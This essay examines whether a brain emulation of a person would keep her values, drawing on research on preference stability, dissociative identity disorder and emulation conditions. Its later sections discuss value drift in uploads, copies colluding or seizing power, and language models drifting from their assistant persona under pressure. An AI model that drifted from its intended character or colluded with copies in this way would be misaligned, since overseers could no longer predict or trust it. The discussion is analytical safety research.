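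The measures also disagreed about who the risk-takers were. Across all pairs of measures, the average correlation was 0.17. Self-descriptions correlated 0.41 with one another, but the average correlation between self-descriptions and actual choices was about 0.1 or lower. Some of this gap is noise, because two unreliable measures can't agree strongly even if they measure the same thing. The highest correlation they can reach is the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

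√(0.61 × 0.25) ≈ 0.39

Correcting for random error by dividing 0.1 by 0.39 gives about 0.26, so the link is still weak. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that reliability explained less than 1% of the differences in how well pairs of measures agreed. They suggest that laboratory gambles may be so tightly structured that they leave little room for people's own tendencies, and that they may partly test skill with numbers. A candidate who says "I'm a cautious person" will probably say so again in five years, but we would learn little from that about how they would bet.

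Preferences might also change too quickly for yearly surveys to detect. Goossens and Knoef (2025), in *Time-varying risk and time preferences*, collected answers from a representative Dutch sample every day for most of March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, and on most days of December. Preferences looked remarkably stable when they compared the two months, with median risk aversion at 1.687 in March and 1.688 in December, on a scale where 0 means indifference to risk. But from day to day, respondents were more averse to risk and more patient when the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital was growing quickly. A very large jump in that growth went with a rise in median risk aversion from 1.69 to 1.77 and a fall in the rate at which people discounted future money from 2.3% to 0.8% a year.

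Goossens and Knoef conclude that preferences vary from day to day and that comparisons between survey waves miss this. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds. They report estimates for 2,266 people, but these seem to be 2,020 people surveyed in March, 246 of whom were counted again in December. If so, most people answered only once, and the daily changes come from comparing different people on different days. Those who answered on a frightening day may have differed from those who answered on a calm one. The shift in risk aversion was also less than a tenth of the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and the same sample's answers to simpler questions showed no change.

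The nearly identical medians don't prove that each person's preferences were stable either. Researchers would have to question the same people day after day to find out how quickly one person's preferences change.

### From stated values to acts

Even steady values would help us predict a copy's behaviour only if people act on them. Nezlek asked 1,903 American students to make nine imaginary choices about dividing points with a stranger, such as whether to take 500 points each or 550 for themselves and 300 for the stranger. About 12% of the students chose too inconsistently to be classified. Among the 1,655 in the final analysis, those who tended to share scored higher on benevolence, universalism and conformity, and those who put themselves first scored higher on power, achievement and hedonism.

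So values and choices are correlated in the expected direction. But a sample of that size can detect a correlation as small as 0.05, and the points were imaginary, so participants gave up nothing by being generous. Earlier experiments with between 46 and 257 students found broadly similar links in games about cooperating, sharing or giving to charity.

People may also need to have a value in mind before they act on it. Nezlek describes an experiment by Tao and Au in which values and sharing were more strongly linked after the researchers had drawn participants' attention to their values or to themselves. Sagiv and colleagues drew 81 students' attention to certain values before a charity game, and concluded that values were influencing what the students gave. These experiments are small, and the research on recalling power shows that such effects can easily disappear in larger ones. But if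 people do need to have a value in mind, that would help explain why Milgram's participants could value a stranger's life and still go on pressing switches, since the experimenter's next request was always more immediate than the principle.

Friends who vouch for a candidate may also be describing the wrong value. Researchers often add benevolence and universalism together, but Nezlek found that the two relate differently to attitudes towards immigrants and refugees in European survey data. People who valued universalism had more favourable attitudes, while benevolence was either unrelated to those attitudes or went with less favourable ones. A candidate's friends and colleagues have mostly seen benevolence, which is kindness to people the candidate knows. They may have little idea how much the candidate cares about strangers, who would be most of the people affected by an emulation's decisions.

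## Whether dissociated identities are separate agents

People with dissociative identity disorder (DID), formerly called multiple personality disorder, report that different identities take control of them at different times, often without remembering what happened under the others. This makes them the strongest candidates for having several selves in one brain. Researchers who survey people's values assume that one person fills in each form, but someone with DID might answer differently on two days and, on the second, deny having seen the form before.

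An agent here is something that has aims and uses what it knows to pursue them. Two identities are separate agents to the extent that they want different things and can't use each other's knowledge. Researchers have tested the identities' knowledge much more than their aims.

### Common in surveys, rare in hospitals

To diagnose dissociative identity disorder, the American manual, DSM-5, requires at least two distinct identity states and memory gaps too large for ordinary forgetting. *Dissociative Identity Disorder and Partial Dissociative Identity Disorder* (Roepke, Priebe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the World Health Organization's newer manual, ICD-11, calls such gaps typical but does not require them. A patient's opinions and tastes in food or clothes can change abruptly and then change back, and some patients at times feel that they are a child or of the other sex. The University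 of Groningen's *Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder do remember separate identities* mentions people who fail to recognise their own children because, at that moment, they can't remember the birth. The dispute over what the identities are does not cast doubt on whether the patients are ill, since most also have post-traumatic stress disorder and 60 to 86% report at least one suicide attempt.

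Dissociative identity disorder (DID) looks common in surveys. Bachrach and Huntjens cite an estimate that 1.5% of American adults have it in a given year, and Roepke and colleagues cite 1.3% for the general population of Europe and the United States. At 1.3%, more than a million Germans would have DID. But in 2023, German psychiatric and psychosomatic hospital departments recorded it as the main diagnosis in only 381 cases and as a secondary diagnosis in 660, together about 0.12% of all their cases. In an earlier review of studies in psychiatric hospitals, the share was 5 to 21%, at least 40 times as high.

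Doctors may be missing cases of the disorder, since specialists say that many patients wait years for the diagnosis and that even close relatives often notice nothing beforehand. The studies may also overcount it, because the standard interviews rely on patients' own accounts and do not require the interviewer to see a change of identity. Patients usually date their first symptoms to between ages 5 and 8, yet the German hospitals recorded no patient under 15. Roepke and colleagues conclude that research has not validated the diagnosis well enough, and that doctors should use it only after ruling out other explanations.

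### Three explanations

The trauma model starts with severe and repeated abuse or neglect in childhood, often by people the child depends on. The child may also have inherited a tendency to dissociate, which means that memories, perceptions or a sense of identity that normally belong together become separated. Dissociating helps the child endure the mistreatment. A version called structural dissociation holds that the personality itself divides. "Apparently normal" parts handle work and childcare and know nothing of the abuse. "Emotional" parts keep the memories and react as if the danger were still present, each with its own way of surviving, such as fighting, fleeing or freezing. If this is right, there should be real barriers between the identities' memories, and their motives should differ, since one part wants to get through the day without thinking of the past while another is still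 defending itself against a past attacker.

According to the sociocognitive model, patients have real troubles, such as unstable emotions and an uncertain sense of who they are, and look for an explanation, which they find in films, books, websites and suggestive therapy. A therapist may treat an angry mood as an identity, for example, or take a patient's lack of abuse memories as a sign of amnesia. The model does not imply that patients are lying, but it does imply that their memory works much like anyone else's and that the identities' motives are one person's motives sorted under different names. In newer versions, many patients did suffer trauma as children, but it is not the direct cause.

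The schema mode model treats a patient's identities as extreme versions of Young's schema modes. Patients avoid painful memories, partly because they believe remembering would make them lose control, and come to believe they can't remember. On this account, knowledge patients acquire in one identity is available in the others but they don't use it, and their motives shift with the mode.

### Knowledge that an identity denies having

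A patient who says "I don't know" may be unable to remember, unwilling to say or mistaken about her own memory. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that would reveal what she knows without relying on her own account.

One way to test amnesia between identities is to check whether patients score below chance. Someone guessing among four options will be right about 25% of the time, so someone who is right only 10% of the time must know enough to avoid the correct answer. Huntjens, Peters and colleagues (2006), in *Inter-identity amnesia in dissociative identity disorder*, gave 22 patients a multiple-choice test on material they had seen in another identity. The patients scored below chance, as did people told to fake amnesia. The two groups favoured different wrong answers, which suggested that the patients were not following a worked-out plan to deceive. The researchers concluded that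 patients hold false beliefs about their own memory, but the test can't rule out that some of them deliberately avoided answers they knew.

A more personal test came from Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally (2012), in *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder*. They recruited 11 patients, all women, who reported between 4 and 39 identities. Each chose an identity that remembered a traumatic past (the trauma identity) and one that did not (the amnesic identity). The test, called a concealed information task, went like this:

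1. In each identity, the patient answered 20 questions about herself, such as her favourite food and the name of her best friend. In the amnesic identity, she also tried to answer for the trauma identity.
2. Two weeks later, in the amnesic identity, she memorised three target words, such as "pancakes", "painting" and "Queen".
3. Words flashed up one at a time. She had 800 milliseconds to press "yes" for a target word or "no" for any other word.
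4. The words that called for "no" included the amnesic identity's own answers, the trauma identity's answers and irrelevant words.

Recognizing a personally meaningful word slows a person's response to it. If a woman has to press "no" for every word on a screen that isn't a target, she takes longer to reject the name of her favourite food than an irrelevant word. If the words she gave as answers in her trauma identity meant nothing to her in her amnesic identity, she should reject them as quickly as irrelevant words.

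| Words that called for "no" | 9 patients | 27 healthy women | 23 simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant words | 462 ms | 449 ms | 471 ms |
| The other identity's answers | 487 ms | 452 ms | 497 ms |
| The tested identity's own answers | 491 ms | 480 ms | 525 ms |

The patients were slower to reject the trauma identity's answers than irrelevant words, although they had said they didn't know these answers. The healthy women had no second identity, so the researchers gave them more irrelevant words in place of its answers, and these did not slow them. The simulators, amateur actresses who had each invented two identities, tried unsuccessfully to hide that they recognised the other identity's answers.

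The results include only nine patients, because one found switching identities on request too strenuous and another turned out not to report amnesia for the other identity's answers. A gap as large as theirs would occur by chance about one time in fifty. But the slightly larger gap for the words they acknowledged as their own was not statistically reliable, so with so few patients the test could not firmly detect even knowledge they admitted having.

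A slow "no" also shows that a word registered, not that the patient could have recalled it. Huntjens and colleagues reply that if the knowledge had been wholly unconscious but still active, patients would have rated the other identity's words as somewhat more relevant to themselves than irrelevant words. The patients' average ratings did differ in that direction (3.7 against 2.6 on a nine-point scale), but the group was too small to show whether the difference was real. The University of Groningen nevertheless announced that offenders with DID know about crimes they committed in another identity, a large extrapolation from a test of details such as favourite foods.

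Another test measures how quickly people sort sentences. They press one key for plainly true statements and another for false ones, and sentences about an event are assigned to the "true" key in one round and the "false" key in another. People are usually faster when something that happened to them shares a key with the true statements. *Transfer of episodic self-referential memory across amnesic identities in dissociative identity disorder* (2018) reports a study of 19 patients, 16 simulators and 41 comparison participants, using recorded stories that asked listeners to imagine themselves in embarrassing scenes. Patients tested in an identity that reported no awareness of the story responded like people who had heard it, and unlike people who hadn't. The simulators, who remembered the story, responded the same way. The test can therefore show that a patient has the knowledge, but not whether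 she sincerely believes she lacks it.

### Recognising a third of someone else's afternoon

Many of the same patients also took part in the study that best supports the barriers, *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory* (Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues, 2021). Each patient heard two dull stories, one in each identity, and repeated each aloud in the first person. One story was about surfing the internet at home and the other about feeding ducks in a park. In a separate experiment, she carried out real tasks, such as drawing shapes in one identity and folding a paper pointer in the other. Later, in the identity she had started in, she had to pick out true sentences about both sets of events from among false ones.

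| Share of true sentences recognised | First story | Second story | First tasks | Second tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients (12 for the stories, 14 for the tasks) | 67% | 35% | 79% | 38% |
| Simulators (14 and 16) | 83% | 1% | 92% | 3% |
| People who had only the first story or tasks (21) | 86% | 2% | 89% | 10% |
| People who had both (20) | 84% | 88% | 93% | 95% |

The patients recognised far more of the other identity's events than people who had never experienced them, but only about half as much as they recognised of their own. They accepted very few of the false sentences, so guessing can't explain the result. Unlike the patients, the simulators exaggerated the amnesia by denying almost everything.

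The patients also differed from one another more than the original article suggested. *Correction* (Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues, November 2026) doubled the published standard deviation for the patients' recognition of the second story, from 18 to 36 percentage points. With an average of 35%, this means that at least one patient recognised about two-thirds of the sentences or more and at least one recognised fewer than a fifth, so some patients may have had a barrier while others had hardly any.

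When participants recognised a sentence, the researchers asked whether they remembered the event or just knew that it had happened. Patients were much less likely to report remembering the other identity's events than their own, but about as likely to report just knowing about them. Marsh and colleagues suggest that patients don't search for memories they believe they can't have, or that they find the memory and attribute it to someone else. This would explain why patients show much more knowledge on indirect tests than when asked directly. The explanation remains a hypothesis because the study did not measure patients' beliefs.

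Other results also point to partial barriers. In 2017, John Morton repeated an earlier word-list experiment with three patients, and two showed amnesia between identities. *The elusive search for a biomarker of dissociative amnesia* (Reinders, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2022) lists this result in a literature table that was later corrected. The table also includes a 2005 study of skill learning in which 31 patients practised a repeated sequence of responses and seemed to lose the benefit after switching identity. But simulators deliberately produced the same pattern, so the study could not establish whether the skill had failed to transfer. The evidence that identities share skills is therefore weaker than the evidence that they share facts, although researchers have repeatedly found that seeing something in one identity speeds up its processing in another.

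Researchers still disagree about how to combine the evidence on amnesia between identities. Beker and colleagues published a meta-analysis in 2024, and McNally and Huntjens responded with a corrected analysis in *Does meta-analytic evidence support inter-identity amnesia in dissociative identity disorder?* (2025). Counting papers would not settle the disagreement, because the same patients appear in many of them. According to Roepke and colleagues, 18 publications on the causes of DID from 2011 to 2021 included only 47 new patients in total.

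### Feelings about the same words

Identities that share most of what they know might still be separate agents if they care about different things. Strouza, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea in *Identity state‐dependent self‐relevance and emotional intensity ratings of words*. Thirteen patients rated 278 Dutch words for how much each concerned them and how negative it was, once in a neutral identity that handled daily life and once in a trauma identity. They rated selected words again an average of about six weeks later. Eleven actors did the same while playing two identities. The researchers also paired 11 healthy women with 11 PTSD patients to represent a neutral and a trauma identity.

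In the trauma state, patients, actors and people with PTSD all rated words about their own trauma as more negative than other unpleasant words. Healthy women rated unpleasant words that concerned them 1.2 points less negative, on a scale from 0 to 4, than unpleasant words that didn't. Patients in the neutral state showed no reliable difference of this kind, and the actors fell in between. The identity that supposedly keeps its distance from the trauma therefore still found the trauma words painful, which is hard to reconcile with a clean division between identities.

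The patients' ratings changed between sessions by about as much as the other groups' ratings did, though Strouza and colleagues describe them as consistent over time. Some change was almost inevitable, because the researchers had selected the words with the most extreme first ratings, and extreme ratings tend to be milder the second time. With 13 patients, the study could have missed a real difference between the groups, and the researchers say they would need a larger sample to show that the groups are equivalent.

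The patients rated their trauma words as more relevant to themselves than the actors did, and Strouza and colleagues see this as further evidence that DID is genuine and comes from trauma. The result does count against the idea that patients are acting. But the actors had no psychiatric disorder and had to imagine the trauma behind the words they rated, so we would expect their ratings to be lower even if every patient had a single self.

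### Brain scans of patients and actors

The same difficulty affects the best-known imaging studies. Reinders and her team used positron emission tomography, which tracks blood flow in the brain, to scan 11 patients in a neutral identity and a trauma identity as they listened to accounts of neutral and traumatic events from their own lives. In the neutral identity, patients either had no memory of the traumatic events or did not recognise them as their own experiences. Areas at the front of the brain that help to control emotion were more active in the neutral identity, while the amygdala and insula, which are involved in fear and bodily feeling, were more active in the trauma identity. Ten people with vivid fantasy lives and eight who were not prone to fantasy simulated the two identities, but neither group reproduced the patients' patterns.

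This is good evidence that patients do something that healthy people can't easily imitate. It is much weaker evidence of two agents, because anyone's brain responds differently when reliving a terrible memory than when keeping emotional distance from it, and the simulators had no such memory to relive. It also comes from a single group of 11 patients, who appear in five journal articles published between 2003 and 2016 and in a book chapter.

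Reinders's team has also looked for lasting differences in brain structure, and in 2021 they proposed that CA1, a small region of the hippocampus, might be a biological marker of dissociative amnesia. Huntjens, Otgaar and colleagues (2022), in *The elusive search for a biomarker of dissociative amnesia*, objected that the team had measured amnesia only by questionnaire and that every DID patient also had PTSD. Of the 80 correlations the team had calculated, three were statistically significant, and about four would be expected by chance. Reinders and colleagues replied that they had only suggested a possible marker. When they limited the test to three memory-related regions, CA1 was still smaller in patients, and a smaller CA1 went with more reported amnesia (a correlation of −0.40). However, they chose this narrower test after seeing the earlier results. Huntjens and colleagues' strongest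 objection may be that a permanent difference in structure can't easily explain memory loss that comes and goes within minutes.

More recent imaging has brought the two sides closer. In *Inter-identity amnesia in dissociative identity disorder resolved* (2024), researchers tested 14 patients in an identity that avoided the trauma, alongside 16 simulators and 16 healthy people. Participants responded as quickly to the trauma identity's trauma words as to the avoidant identity's own. The patients were slowest overall, and the trauma identity's words produced more activity in frontal and parietal regions of their brains, which the researchers interpret as patients' extra effort to control what they know. They propose replacing the term "inter-identity amnesia" with "inter-identity avoidance". Huntjens's group, on the other side of the debate, had already reached a similar conclusion. In their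 2022 reply, Reinders and colleagues also denied claiming that dissociation removes traumatic memories from awareness, and wrote that patients may remember a traumatic event but believe that it didn't happen to them.

### One person who disowns what she knows

The identities differ most clearly in what they regard as their own. A patient in one identity will sincerely say that a memory, a favourite song or a childhood belongs to somebody else. Feelings also differ, though less than the theory of structural dissociation implies. Much, but not all, of the factual knowledge a patient has in one identity is available in the others, and the amount varies between patients.

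There is little evidence about aims. In 2016 Huntjens and colleagues asked 12 patients, each in a trauma identity and in an avoidant one, to describe memories that defined them and goals for the future. The trauma identities produced more memories of trauma, but the avoidant identities had access to such memories too. The patients had a higher proportion of avoidance goals than people with PTSD did. One person could have a motive to avoid things in every identity, and it would explain why she sometimes refuses to accept her past as hers. None of these experiments tested whether a patient will carry out in one identity a plan she made in another, or whether two identities would work against each other when something real was at stake. We would learn more about separate agency from either test than from another word-list experiment.

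Treatment results are also weak evidence that the identities are not separate agents. In schema therapy, therapists accept that patients feel divided but relabel the identities as modes of one person. Bachrach and Huntjens report that six of eight patients treated this way no longer met the criteria for DID at follow-up, and neither did any of the five patients in a trial of another therapy, developed for emotional disorders. If the identities were separate agents, we would not expect them to stop being separate so readily. But both studies were tiny and had no comparison groups, and a patient who stops reporting identities may only have learned to describe herself differently.

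Ordinary people report much less dissociation than people with DID. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a meta-analysis of 15,219 people who rated their dissociative experiences on a 100-point scale. Average scores were between 8 and 12 in ordinary populations and 49 among people with DID. Most people with DID also have PTSD, so some of what researchers attribute to divided identities may be an effect of trauma. For both reasons, we can't treat DID as an exaggerated version of what happens in everyone.

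If knowledge passes between identities even in people who report the most severe separation known, separate stores of knowledge are very unlikely in someone like Ruth, who remembers at dinner what she did on the ward. She could still share the patients' habit of not using what she knows when it is painful. If a resolution she makes at the hospital doesn't affect what she does at her father's table, she is more likely to be avoiding it than to have lost it, and a friend who reminded her of it in the car might change what she does that evening.

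## What an emulation would inherit and what its circumstances would change

Suppose scientists scan the brain of Ruth, the pharmacist, and run an unedited copy. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), a paper on whom to copy first, assumes that a sufficiently detailed copy would inherit the person's traits and then be shaped by its own experiences. Both assumptions are reasonable, but "traits" is too simple a description of what the copy would inherit. It would get everything that makes Ruth act differently from one situation to the next, and it would start life in a situation unlike any she had known.

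### Everything she might do

An emulation reproduces the causes of behaviour. Ruth's silence at her father's table and her telephone calls have their causes in the same brain, so a faithful copy must inherit both. It should argue over a dangerous prescription and go quiet at the sound of her father's voice. Trait theorists would call this inheritance a distribution of states, interactionists a set of links between situations and responses, and theorists of several selves a repertoire of self-states. All three groups should expect the copy to inherit the whole of it.

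The copy would also inherit Ruth's responses to situations she has never faced. She has never had another person completely in her power, so neither she nor her friends know how she would treat one. But her brain would respond in some way, and the copy's would respond in the same way. The copy would also inherit her limited knowledge of herself. If we asked it whether it could be cruel, its answer would be as sincere as Ruth's and no better as evidence.

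Engineers have only begun to work out how to measure a real copy's likeness to the original. Zanichelli and colleagues rate models partly on whether a complete personality emerges from the simulated neurons, and separately on whether the model behaves correctly in conditions unlike those used to fit it. A model of Ruth could do well on the ward and badly everywhere else. Small errors also build up over time. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap suggested accepting differences smaller than those between trials in the same brain. That is sensible for neurons, but a person's behavior varies widely, so a copy could stay within Ruth's range while doing the worst things in it more often than she does. ZAPBench, one of the field's most advanced benchmarks, tests how well models predict 30 seconds of a young zebrafish's brain activity from the previous 10 seconds. Testing whether a copy still had someone's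 values after ten years would require a very different benchmark.

### The mood on the day of the scan

Ruth's memories and habits probably depend largely on how her neurons connect, while her mood on a given afternoon depends more on which neurons are firing and which hormones are in her blood. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues surveyed 22 people who work on preserving human brains and bodies for possible revival (*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, 2025). Of the 21 who chose a standard answer, 17 agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of changes in the connections between neurons and in their strength, not of molecular details. Many of these people have a stake in the answer because they are counting on preserved brain structure being enough. Even so, four respondents said no indirect measurement could convince them that a preserved brain still held a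 person's memories and identity.

In the process Zanichelli and colleagues describe, scientists set the model's parameters from recordings of a living brain but map that brain's wiring after death. The copy would therefore combine Ruth as she was during the recordings with Ruth as she was when she died. If she was ill or grieving during the recordings, some of that could end up in the parameters and be mistaken for her character. If the data didn't capture her temporary state, the engineers would have to decide how the copy feels when it starts, even if they meant to leave it unedited.

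One bad afternoon hardly matters over a lifetime, because other afternoons offset it. It would matter much more if Ruth were scanned that afternoon and the operators started every copy from that scan. A thousand copies would all begin in the same bad mood, and averaging over them would not remove it, at least until it wore off. For copies that run for only an hour or two, Ruth's state on the day of the scan would work like a trait.

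Operators could also start an emulation from a good moment in the person's life. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson expected employers in a society of emulations to start them from rested states and to make short-lived copies for single tasks. A copy that always feels fresh from a holiday might be kinder and more patient than Ruth. Her friends have known her tired as well as rested, so they would be vouching for someone slightly different from the person they know.

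### Her brain without her body

Zanichelli and colleagues set out both sides of the dispute over whether the copy also needs a version of Ruth's body. Those who think it needs one point out that brains deteriorate without sensation and movement, and that skills such as handwriting are suited to the limbs they were learned with. Hormones and other chemicals from the body also constantly affect the brain, so the copy may need the right chemistry to have Ruth's temperament and drives.

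Those who disagree argue that lasting identity lies in long-term memories and personality traits stored in the brain, while passing states such as moods depend more on the rest of the body. People lose limbs and organs, or hear through artificial cochleas, without becoming someone else. On this view, a simple simulated body would be enough, as long as the copy could sense and act through it and learn to use it.

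This second view is convincing about who the copy would be, but less so about what it would do. Someone with an artificial leg still gets hungry, tired and frightened, because the rest of the body keeps working. The effects of hormones pass only because the body keeps changing its hormone levels. If the engineers fixed the simulated stress hormones slightly too high, the copy would be on edge for as long as it ran. If they left out hunger, fatigue and fear, it might be steadier than Ruth, but it might also stop checking doses twice. In either case, her traits and memories could be intact.

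### What else would change on the first day

The people in the long-term studies of traits and values kept most of their old lives. Even emigrants, whose lives change more than most, keep their bodies, go on ageing and still need money. A copy would lose most of what kept its original steady, all at once.

Nobody could dismiss the copy or cut its pay, so if Ruth's concern was for patients, the copy might argue with doctors more freely than she did.

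If Ruth survived the scan, she would still have her job, her friends and her father, and the copy would have only her memories of them. If the scan destroyed her brain, as mapping at this level of detail does today, her family would be mourning her and might not accept the copy as Ruth. *3. Uploading*, part of a series of posts on AI and ethics, proposes that all the copies of a person should share the original person's single vote and set of rights, so each of a thousand copies of Ruth would have a thousandth of a vote.

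The copy could have less power than the original person, or more. Its operators could control whom it talks to, how fast it thinks and whether it continues to exist, which is far more than experimenters or employers have controlled. But they might also put it in charge of something, and studies of power suggest that even honest people take more for themselves once they can.

Each of these changes could bring out behaviour that was rare or absent in Ruth's life, without altering a single connection in her brain.

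### A thousand years in one

Early emulations might run more slowly than people, as the Fudan simulation did. With better hardware they could run much faster, and they would then soon experience more time than the evidence on human stability covers.

| Speed of the copy | Subjective time in one calendar year | Calendar time until it outlasts the longest follow-up (63 years) | Correlation with its original values after one calendar year |
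|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 1 year | 63 years | 0.98 |
| 10 times | 10 years | 6.3 years | 0.82 |
| 100 times | 100 years | 7½ months | 0.13 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 years | 23 days | Practically 0 |

In the last column, we assume that the yearly stability of 0.98, which we estimated from 11 years of Dutch data, continues indefinitely. This assumption goes far beyond the evidence and could be wrong in either direction. In the longest personality studies, correlations seemed to level off instead of falling to zero, perhaps because people's genes and some of their surroundings stayed the same. Those influences would have shaped the copy's wiring, but they would not continue to stabilise it unless the engineers had modelled them, so the copy might drift faster than a living person. It might also drift more slowly, since some human change comes from ageing and from events such as migration,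 which the operators could leave out.

Speed would also cut the copy off from people. For a copy running at 1,000 times human speed, a person's five-second pause before answering a question would last 83 minutes, and a two-hour lunch with Ruth's father would last 83 days. At that speed, it would have to live alone or among other fast copies. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* concedes that running a copy 10,000 times faster than everything around it might drive it insane, but holds that any competent scheme would avoid this. Operators could slow the copy down whenever it dealt with people, but they would then lose much of the benefit of its speed.

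Hanson expected that a mind would become less useful after roughly a century of subjective experience, and that employers would then return it to an earlier state. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through a century in about five weeks. Resetting the copy would undo any drift away from Ruth, but it would also erase everything the copy had learned since.

### One decision in a thousand

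Copying also turns rare behaviour into likely behaviour. If there is a probability p that one decision is harmful, and the decisions are independent, the probability of at least one harmful act in n decisions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each decision independently carries a 0.1% chance of a harmful act, the chance of at least one harmful act in 1,000 decisions is 63%. Most of us would call a person who behaves well 999 times out of 1,000 trustworthy, and over a few important decisions we would probably be right. But to keep the chance of any harmful act in 1,000 decisions below 1%, the chance per decision would have to be about one in 100,000.

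The formula assumes that each decision is independent, which often won't be true of copies of one person. Suppose that Ruth never does harm at random, but that one situation in every thousand reliably leads her to do it. If all 1,000 copies face the same situation, there is a 0.1% chance that they all do harm and a 99.9% chance that none does. The expected number of harmful acts is still one, but the operators now face a tiny risk of a disaster instead of a large risk of a single lapse. If the copies work in different posts and each meets a different situation, the chance that at least one does harm goes back to 63%. Spreading copies across many jobs would therefore soon reveal Ruth's worst responses, though only in one or two copies at a time.

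We may also be unsure what kind of person Ruth is. Suppose nine candidates in ten never do harm and the tenth does harm in 1% of decisions. A candidate picked at random still has an average rate of 0.1%, but the chance that 1,000 copies of that person do any harm is only 10%. If they do any, we should expect about ten harmful acts, because every copy has the same fault. The copies' decisions are also not independent if the copies can talk to each other, since one that refuses an order makes it easier for the rest to refuse, and one that cheats may make it easier for the rest to cheat.

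When people chose between kidney patients on whom opinion was divided, they went against their own usual answer about one time in eight. By the same arithmetic, if eleven copies of Ruth judged such a case independently and took a vote, the majority would go against her usual answer only about one time in a thousand. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research organisation Forethought, suggests votes of this kind as a way to remove random changes in values. But a vote can't remove what all the copies share, so if Ruth's usual answer is prejudiced, the majority will almost always give that answer too.

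### Would it still want what Ruth wanted?

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* is the most hopeful source on this question. It argues that a person's copy would still want to protect the same family and see the same problems solved, so a more capable mind can share the goals of a less capable one. It also holds that some people's copies would remain devoted to their originals in nearly all circumstances. But it expects a copy to drift if someone makes it once and then leaves it alone. The copy would have to keep studying its original to know exactly what she wanted, and eventually it might care about her only a little.

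One commenter replied that their own values had changed in ten years, so a fast copy would soon diverge. The post's author answered that we usually endorse such changes. The commenter thought this was mostly a tautology, since we judge the change by the values it gave us. They could also imagine a version of themselves, hundreds of years on, that would horrify them. The evidence supports the commenter. People in the choice blindness experiments defended opinions they had never held, so a person's approval of who they have become is weak evidence that the change was an improvement. The earlier self's opinion would be better evidence, and an emulation's operators could get it by starting the saved earlier copy and telling it what the later one had done.

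*AGI and Lock-in* gives four reasons why people's goals change: their bodily condition changes, as when they are starving; they get older; other people press them to adopt new values; and they come across new information or arguments. An emulation need not starve or age. But its operators would choose who it talked to, and at 1,000 times human speed it could hear more arguments in a month than Ruth would in the rest of her life. *AGI and Lock-in* also notes that people's values seem to be spread across habits of thought, intuitions and rules of thumb, rather than stored separately from what they know. If so, almost anything the emulation learned might shift its values a little.

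Some of those shifts would be improvements, so the operators would need a way to tell drift from learning. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests several signs of drift. The copy's judgement might plainly contradict something its earlier self valued. The earlier self, given a fair summary, might say that the later one had broken a rule it never wanted broken. Or the judgement might depend on something the copy itself thinks irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

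Human values might also fail without drifting. AI safety writer Wei Dai compares people to machine-learning systems, which often work well on inputs like those in their training and badly on others. Attackers can also make these systems produce absurd results with inputs that look ordinary. Dai suspects that people behave sensibly only in a small range of possible situations and badly in many of the situations around it. He cites Nazism and cults as cases in which some people found inputs that made others behave badly. One reply was that people can reason explicitly and notice when an intuition is wrong, and that such reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the one humans evolved in. Dai answered that people can be persuaded by wrong arguments, and that their reasoning can err in the same direction as their intuition.

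People have built hospitals and courts in conditions no ancestor ever faced, so their judgement can't be as brittle as an image classifier's. But they did it slowly, with other people to correct them, and in Milgram's experiments, a polite experimenter needed only about an hour to get many people to act against a value they held. An emulated copy would have less company and, if it ran fast, little outside correction. Its operators, or anyone else who could talk to it, could also try thousands of arguments on fresh copies until one worked.

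*3. Uploading* objects to the plan even if the copy never changes. It points out that having human desires doesn't make people devoted to other people's desires, and that Stalin's values were human too. Ruth's copy would look after itself and the people it loved, as she does, but it could also think faster and multiply. The post concludes that uploading would be more dangerous than AI unless much more capable AI systems, already aligned with human interests, enforced the law. In the debate under *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, the author suggested copying more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the decent ones could restrain the rest. Societies deal with bad people this way now, and it might work for copies of different people. It would work less well for a thousand copies of Ruth, who would share her weaknesses. They might not even cooperate, since each copy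 would pursue its own happiness, as *AGI and Lock-in* notes, and two of them might both want to be the daughter their father talks to.

Today's language models offer a rough comparison, because they too can be steady in some settings and not in others. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested three open models and found a pattern in their internal activity that measures how close a model is to its usual character, a helpful assistant. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to that character when helping with coding or writing, but moved away from it when a user was in distress or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in a model's position on this measure, but only about 10% of the change from its previous position. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*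 (2026) cites earlier work in which a model drifted from its assigned character within eight rounds of talking to itself. It also cites a 2025 essay by the blogger Nostalgebraist, who argues that developers never fully defined the assistant character. Ruth also varies with whoever is talking to her, and copies that talked only to each other might drift too. But she has one life's memories and relationships behind her, while a model has learned to continue the speech of countless characters, so drift in a model is poor evidence of how far a copied person would move.

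### Running the same morning again

An emulation would allow an experiment that psychologists have never been able to do. Darley and Batson couldn't have retested a hurried seminarian on a quieter day, because he would have recognised the groaning man in the doorway. A copy of Ruth started from a saved file would have no memory of earlier runs, so testers could give it the same morning 1,000 times, with time to spare in half the runs and none in the other half.

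The testers could then separate sources of variation that other studies mix together. If the software contains no randomness, identical inputs will always produce the same act, so they would have to vary something trivial, such as the noise in the simulated neurons. Differences between those runs would show how much Ruth's behaviour depends on chance. Changing only the situation would reveal her if-then profile. Starting from scans made on different days would show how much her mood contributes.

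The testers could also examine Ruth's motives. In an afternoon, they could create a dangerous but untraceable error, which she may never face in ordinary life, and her response would show whether she acts from concern for patients or fear of trouble. They could also run a copy of her for fifty subjective years, then put it through the same morning and compare its choices with those of the copy that had just started.

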